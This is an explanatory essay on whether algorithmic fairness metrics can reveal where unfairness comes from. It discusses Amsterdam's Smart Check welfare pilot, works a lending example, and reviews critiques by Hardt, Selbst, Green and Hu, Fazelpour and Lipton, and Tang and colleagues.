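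Stopping the pilot also did not make the process fair. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to caseworkers who were also biased. Like the pilot model, they were biased against Dutch nationals and women, and nobody established whose bias was larger. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

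De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That was reasonable for the threshold, but the labels were a harder problem because more records of the same kind would have come from the same caseworkers' suspicions. A random sample of applications would avoid this. Groot Wassink later announced a similar trial for the city's human process, which would add random checks to those based on suspicion, in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the city council. He conceded there that the city could not fully prevent human bias. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases but also trouble about 970 other people.

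De Zwart thinks the city was using AI on the wrong problem, which better data would not have fixed. He asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms and wants agencies to stop using them now (van Trigt, 2026). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews such systems for ministries, would allow them for welfare under strict conditions. Such conditions may not win over benefit recipients. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

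The pilot's measurements could not settle this last dispute. The Participation Council had called the project disproportionate before anyone measured its bias, and a model with equal error rates would have faced the same complaint. But much of the complaint also applies to caseworkers, who select people on suspicion too, and national law still obliges the city to penalise claimants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, accepts that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to focus on benefits that lag behind the cost of living, and on the paperwork and distrust that claimants face.

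## The argument that none of the three explains where unfairness comes from

Nobody in Amsterdam could say how much of the disparity in Smart Check's results came from applicants' circumstances and how much from past investigators' suspicions. Several critics argue that the field's usual methods cannot answer this kind of question.

An explanation of where unfairness comes from must describe how a disparity arose and give a reason to think that history unfair. To be useful, it should also identify something that someone could change. Suppose group B repays loans less often because many of its members are in their first jobs. This explains the disparity, but it identifies a source of unfairness only if the lender or someone else treats people at the start of their careers wrongly.

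The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Common fairness measures use only people's groups, recorded outcomes, and decisions or scores. Different processes can produce identical figures, as Hardt and colleagues proved for one pair of cases.
2. Whether a disparity is unjust, and who should put it right, depends on the process behind it. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, take this point from political philosophy.
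3. Many of these processes work through laws and institutions and need no prejudiced decision maker, as Green and Hu emphasise in *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018).
4. Researchers usually leave those institutions outside the system they study. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this an abstraction error.
5. Measuring, mitigating and documenting a model's bias therefore do not, by themselves, explain where the unfairness comes from.

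These works belong to a larger literature. Weinberg (2022), in *Rethinking Fairness*, reviewed 58 critiques of technical fairness methods, all from 2015 to 2021.

### Two histories behind the same records

In the lender's records, 60% of group A and 40% of group B repaid. Two very different histories could lie behind those figures:

- **Job exclusion.** Employers kept members of group B out of better-paid jobs, so fewer of them could repay. The records are correct.
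- **Recording errors.** Group B repaid as often as group A, but one branch wrongly recorded 80 of its repaid loans as defaults. In fact, 240 of the 400 borrowers repaid.

If everything else in the files, including incomes and districts, is the same in both cases, every figure the lender calculates from the files is the same too.

| | Job exclusion | Recording errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded repayment rate in group B | 40% | 40% |
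| Recorded true positive rate in group B | 80% | 80% |
| Ratio of approval rates in an audit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reweighing: weight of a recorded default in group B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Actual repayment rate in group B** | 40% | 60% |
| **Actual true positive rate in group B** | 80% | about 58% |

The last figure assumes the errors are spread evenly over group B's recorded defaults. The model would then have approved about 11 of the 80 people, so it would have approved 139 of the 240 who repaid. The lender would believe it satisfied equality of opportunity while approving 80% of group A's repayers and 58% of group B's.

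The remedies also differ. If the cause is recording errors, the lender can correct the 80 records, retrain the model and repair the credit histories it damaged. If the cause is job exclusion, the records contain nothing to correct. The main remedy is then up to employers and their regulators, though the lender may choose to bear some of the cost. Reweighing makes the same change in both cases, and in the first it leaves the 80 people who repaid marked as defaulters.

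### Why the features do not settle it

Hardt and colleagues call a measure *oblivious* if it depends only on how often each combination of group, outcome, and decision or score occurs. Demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity are all oblivious. Eight counts are enough to calculate all three for the lender.

The pair of cases in their proof, mentioned earlier, contrasts a score that profiles people by group with one that uses only income. They constructed it as follows, with two groups of equal size and both group *a* and outcome *y* coded as 1 or −1:

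- **Profiling.** People in group 1 repay with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, and people in group −1 with probability 12%. Each person's financial record equals *y* plus random noise. The most accurate score *s* adds the person's group to their record.
- **Income.** Each person has an income *s*, which follows the same distribution within each group as the profiling score. They then repay with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²ˢ).

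By Bayes' rule, the last formula also gives the chance of repayment in the profiling case. Someone with a score of 0.5 therefore has a 73% chance of repaying in either case, and every oblivious measure gives the same result for both cases.

Access to the features does not help much. An investigator with the group marker, the financial record and the income would find that income equals the sum of the other two, which is consistent with both cases. To tell the cases apart, the investigator has to know what the columns mean and how the values came about.

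The lender's two histories extend the point to labels, which are correct in both of Hardt and colleagues' cases. A calculation that uses only the files must give the same answer whenever the files are the same. This doesn't establish how often two plausible histories fit the same files, and outside knowledge will often rule one of them out.

### Where researchers draw the boundary

Selbst and colleagues describe three ways to draw the boundary of a system. In the *algorithmic frame*, researchers ask only how accurately a model links features to labels. In the *data frame*, where most fairness research takes place, they also question the features and labels. The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions around the model.

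Their example is a court in which judges see risk scores but do not always follow them, so we can infer little about who goes to jail from a guarantee about the scores. The same can happen at the lender. Suppose its model approves 50% of each group, and loan officers overrule 10% of approvals in group A and 30% in group B. The final approval rates are 45% and 35%, although the model satisfies demographic parity.

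Assumptions about the world before the data existed matter just as much. Selbst and colleagues cite work by Friedler and others on two common ones: that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter ("what you see is what you get"), and that the groups are, on the whole, similar with respect to the task ("we're all equal"). At the lender, job exclusion makes the first assumption true and the second, that the groups repay equally, false. Recording errors do the reverse. A lender that chooses a fairness measure without looking into the data's history is in effect guessing which assumption holds.

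Green and Hu argue that researchers leave out much of what causes unfairness because they often look for biased judgements by individuals. Laws and institutions can systematically favour one group without any such judgements. In the COMPAS dispute, both sides took the difference in base rates as a starting point. Green and Hu trace that difference to centuries of discrimination, including segregation, police brutality and underfunded public services. They argue that using even a well-calibrated score therefore punishes Black defendants for circumstances that discrimination created.

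Their explanation also has a gap, because they treat a difference in arrests as a difference in reoffending. If policing causes part of the difference in arrests, that part could also be unjust, but it would need a different remedy than underfunded services would. Critics and lenders alike need evidence beyond a base rate to infer the history behind it.

Green and Hu also ask whether a tool serves a just purpose. Sentencing is meant to deter crime, rehabilitate offenders, deliver just punishment and keep dangerous people from offending again. Only the last of these aims has good data for a model to learn from, so a risk score may lead judges to give that aim more weight without any public debate. In a later paper, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Green warns that algorithms can satisfy mathematical standards of fairness and still worsen oppression, and calls for a shift from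 "formal" to "substantive" fairness.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Political philosophers who work in *ideal theory* describe a perfectly just society and treat distance from it as injustice. Those who work in *non-ideal theory* start from actual complaints and ask what causes the problem, what would help and who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most fairness methods are ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an equality they would expect in a fair world, measure how far a model departs from it, and reduce the gap.

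This approach can overlook some injustices. A judge who refuses parole to everyone, whatever the facts of their cases, treats all groups equally but still wrongs the prisoners who deserved release. The approach can also treat different injustices as the same. In US higher education, Asian students are overrepresented relative to White students despite a history of anti-Asian discrimination, while Black students are underrepresented because of a history of anti-Black discrimination. Both gaps violate demographic parity, which gives no reason to respond to them differently.

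Closing a gap without regard to its cause may even reinforce it. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment on application records from a computer science graduate programme. The method had to equalise admission rates for men and women without using gender, so it favoured applicants in subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. Women who applied in male-dominated subfields such as machine learning, where women were most needed, were worse off.

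The question of responsibility is even harder. Ideal theorists often assume *strict compliance*, meaning that nearly everyone does what justice requires. In the job exclusion case, employers have not complied, and the lender needs to know what it owes people whom others have wronged. It cannot work that out from the approval ratio of 0.67 or from an estimate that 10 points of the gap arise through income. Fazelpour and Lipton likewise object that causal methods can trace how group membership affects a decision but include no theory of who should respond.

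They interpret the conflicts between fairness measures in the same way. A lender controls only its own decisions, so it cannot remove every disparity that other people's decisions have produced. Choosing a measure therefore requires someone to decide which disparity matters most in the circumstances, and that choice is not arbitrary.

Fazelpour and Lipton consider the measures useful diagnostics and want to keep them. They object to organisations that treat a good result as certification that a system is fair. The hiring company Pymetrics, for example, relied on demographic parity alone when it claimed that its system was "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

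### Debiasing as public policy

*Beyond Debiasing* (Balayn and Gürses, 2021) examines how much governments that require debiasing should expect of it. The report was written for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations. According to EDRi's *If AI is the problem, is debiasing the solution?*, policymakers who promote debiasing as the main answer to structural inequality risk greatly underestimating the social, economic and political problems. The report called the EU's approach "technocratic" and asked the EU to address the imbalance of power between the organisations that develop or use AI and the people subject to it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI cannot be regulated by technical measures alone*.

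The lending example supports part of this. A law that made the lender debias its training data would impose the same duty whether the bias came from job exclusion or recording errors, and it would place no duty on the employers in either case. But other laws could apply alongside it. In a thesis on the EU AI Act, Deman (2026) describes the Act as product-safety regulation that addresses bias through technical duties and is ill-suited to discrimination as a legal and moral concept. On this reading, the Act plays a supporting role, and courts still judge discrimination under existing equality law. Deman also finds ambiguous wording in the Act and a gap concerning emergent bias, so even its supporting role is uncertain.

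### Measuring conditions instead of people

The most developed technical proposal comes from Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*. *Structural injustice* is disadvantage that institutions, practices and environments produce, even where nobody now intends to discriminate. Tang and colleagues want researchers to measure it through *social determinants*, which must meet three conditions:

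1. A social determinant describes a context that people share, such as a neighbourhood or a school, and not an individual.
2. Social forces, such as decisions about funding, substantially shape how it varies from one context to another.
3. If it is an average over people, the boundaries of the context must not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil is a social determinant, but a postcode is only a label. The racial make-up of a postcode area also counts as a social determinant. That of a "redlined" district does not, because the makers of the redlining maps drew its boundaries according to the race of the residents. The distinction matters in practice because a government can improve the schools or the air in a postcode area, but nobody can improve the postcode itself. For the lender, district is a label, and the number of well-paid jobs within reach of each district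 would be a social determinant.

Such an analysis is often impossible with standard data. The Adult census data, for example, contain no addresses. Tang and colleagues also argue that causal graphs of individuals are a poor fit, because people and places influence each other. A rise in one person's income slightly changes the neighbourhood, which affects the neighbours, but standard causal methods assume that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Their claim that earlier causal research leaves out location is too sweeping, since both Kusner and colleagues and Plečko and Bareinboim discussed examples that include it.

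#### A theorem about admissions

Tang and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how a remedy based only on a sensitive attribute can create a new disadvantage. In the model, a selective college reserves places for an underrepresented minority, whose members live mostly in the poorer of two regions. Applicants from the rich region are better prepared on average, but within each region the minority and the majority are equally well prepared.

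Let F_rich(q) and F_poor(q) be the shares of each region's applicants who reach a given standard *q*. Majority applicants from the poor region then need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region, unless this condition holds:

max over q of F_rich(q) / F_poor(q) ≥ minority admission rate / majority admission rate

Suppose 300 minority and 600 majority applicants compete for 120 places, and the college reserves 60 for the minority. The admission rates are 20% and 10%, so the right-hand side is 2. In the model, the college takes the top 20% of minority applicants and the top 10% of majority applicants in each region. The lowest successful scores might be:

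| | Wide gap between regions | Narrow gap between regions |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants from the rich region | 85 | 80 |
| Majority applicants from the poor region | 75 | 82 |

When the gap is narrow, majority applicants from the poor region face the higher bar, even though they had worse schools. Tang and colleagues call it a paradox that the quota becomes more likely to cause this harm as the regions become more equal. A larger quota also makes the harm more likely.

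The paradox depends on the college admitting the same share of each group from both regions, an assumption that the proof requires but the theorem does not list. This already lowers the bar for the poor region. If the college instead set one cut-off for the minority and one for the majority, the paradox would disappear but the harm would remain, since majority applicants from the poor region would face a higher bar than minority applicants from the rich region however wide the regional gap.

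Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also excludes discrimination within a region or school. The US Supreme Court ruled strict racial quotas unconstitutional in 1978. Tang and colleagues also find that giving minority applicants extra credit in a broader review can help those from the rich region most, and that plans admitting the top students of every school, as in Texas, move places from the rich region to the poor one regardless of applicants' race.

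#### Incomes and cancer screening

Census data from California show how much people with the same sensitive attributes can differ. Tang and colleagues sorted areas of at least 100,000 residents by the Area Deprivation Index, a ranking of socio-economic disadvantage, and compared the annual incomes of African American women.

| Deprivation of the area | Median income of African American women |
|---|---|
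| Low | $38,000 |
| Middle | $23,800 |
| High | $18,800 |

An audit that treated these women as one group would miss a twofold difference. But the figures do not show that the areas caused it. People with low incomes may move to cheaper areas, and an index of disadvantage is related to income almost by design.

In a further test, more directly relevant to mitigation, Tang and colleagues trained models to predict income from census data and then enforced demographic parity by race. With one simple model, the overall racial gap in positive predictions fell from 13 percentage points to 1.2, but the remaining gap was 0.8 points in areas of low deprivation, 5.9 in areas of middle deprivation and 11.1 in areas of high deprivation. The gap was widest in the most deprived areas for five of the six models they tested, so a good overall figure concealed where the disparity was worst.

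For a medical example, Tang and colleagues used about 54,000 mammography records from 2012 to 2022 from OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system. White women in the most deprived areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than White women in the least deprived areas, although the same guideline applied everywhere. The researchers suggest transport and access to care as possible reasons.

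They then simulated what earlier screening might achieve:

1. They created 100,000 simulated people in each region, aged 20 to 99, and used national cancer rates to determine whether and when each developed breast cancer.
2. They gave 10,000 people in the poor region a first screening, at ages drawn from that region's real pattern.
3. They repeated this with ages drawn from the rich region's pattern.
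4. They counted an early detection whenever the first screening came no later than the start of the cancer.

Early detections rose about 7%, from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. The simulation depends on the assumption that people continue regular screening after the first one, and it leaves out genetic and other influences on cancer. Tang and colleagues state that it supports no causal claims about structural barriers. Some improvement was also bound to appear, because earlier first screenings reach more people before a cancer begins. The simulation therefore roughly estimates the benefit, but it does not show why women in deprived areas are screened later or which policy would change that.

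#### What social determinants add

Social determinants are most useful for identifying something that someone could change, which explanations in fairness research usually lack. They are less useful for explaining the history behind the unfairness. Tang and colleagues propose a measure called *Social Determinant Parity*, which compares outcomes across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services. If people in deprived areas are recorded as repaying less often, the cause could be a lack of jobs or a branch that records payments badly, and the measure would be the same. Demographic parity has the same limit, because both are calculated from recorded data.

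The measure also does not explain why a condition is unjust. The definition requires social forces to shape a condition, but not every condition that society shapes is unjust. Tang and colleagues also warn of "proxy laundering", in which an organisation uses area deprivation as a legally acceptable stand-in for race. They recommend using social determinants for audits and generally keeping them out of decisions about individuals.

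### When existing methods do find a source

The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues is the clearest answer to the critics. It explained how the unfairness arose (the software used cost as a stand-in for need), why it was objectionable (the programme was meant for sick people) and what could be changed (the label).

The lender, too, could check its label against a second source. If 80 of group B's 240 recorded defaults are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 20, checked against the original payments, is less than 1 in 3,000. A clean sample would therefore make errors on that scale very unlikely, but it would not prove that employers had excluded anyone. The lender would need evidence about employers to show that, such as experiments with matched job applications. An investigator could start with the branch named in the warning on the lender's model card.

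The family of methods for understanding bias was always meant to cover its social origins, but few studies look for causes. The critics therefore object more to what researchers mostly do than to what the three families could include.

A tool can also be useful without explaining anything. Buyl and De Bie list eight inherent limitations of technical fairness methods, but still conclude that such methods can be useful if people are clear about what the methods can do. The lender's 20-point gap is a reason to examine the branch's records and the job market, even though it explains neither. This answers people who would discard the measures, but it doesn't justify a company presenting one as proof of fairness.

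In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), Sahlgren goes further and argues that ideal and non-ideal methods complement each other because they answer different questions. He describes six non-ideal approaches. Researchers can reduce a particular wrong without first defining perfect fairness, rank the available models, or treat equality as a long-term goal and plan the steps towards it. They can also replace convenient assumptions with facts about the history behind the data, how people use a model's outputs, and whether others are meeting their obligations.

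Some of these approaches suit the lender well because they let it rank five candidate models without knowing what a perfect one would look like. But the methods complement each other only if someone carries out all the parts. If a lender measures bias, reweighs its data and publishes a model card, but nobody checks the payments or studies the employers, it still can't explain where the unfairness comes from.

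### Acting before the cause is known

Waiting for a full explanation could leave people without help for years. The documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, defines unfairness by its harm to people rather than its cause, because the causes are hard to tell apart and often make each other worse. Sahlgren similarly reports the view that people can recognise an injustice before they know what perfect justice would be.

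The effect of a lender's policy depends on where the unfairness comes from. Suppose the lender approves 80 more people in group B to reach demographic parity. Under job exclusion, at least 48 of them would default, as in the earlier calculation, which could damage their credit records. Under recording errors, about 101 of the 240 people it had refused would repay, and a lender that could identify them might correct its mistake without any new defaults.

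Other steps make sense whichever history is true. The lender could let applicants see and dispute the defaults on their files, which would expose recording errors and do little harm if there were none. It could also have someone review refusals that depend on a single recorded default. Acting before the explanation is known is easiest to defend when the step is inexpensive, reversible and reasonable under every plausible explanation.

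### The version that survives

Obermeyer and colleagues' study refutes the claim that these methods can never find a source of unfairness. But nobody can identify a source by calculating measures, weights or audit ratios from the recorded data alone, because a different history could have produced the same data. Causal methods can identify a source only to the extent that evidence from outside the data supports their assumptions. Even then, someone must judge whether the process was unfair and who should change it.

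Anyone who uses a favourable figure as a defence therefore has more to explain. A lender that cites equal true positive rates should also explain why it trusts its labels. If it blames employers for group B's lower repayment rate, it should be able to cite evidence that rules out its own mistakes.

Whether unfairness is structural depends on the facts of each case, so the argument does not show that most of it is. At the lender, for example, one careless branch could cause the whole difference in repayment.
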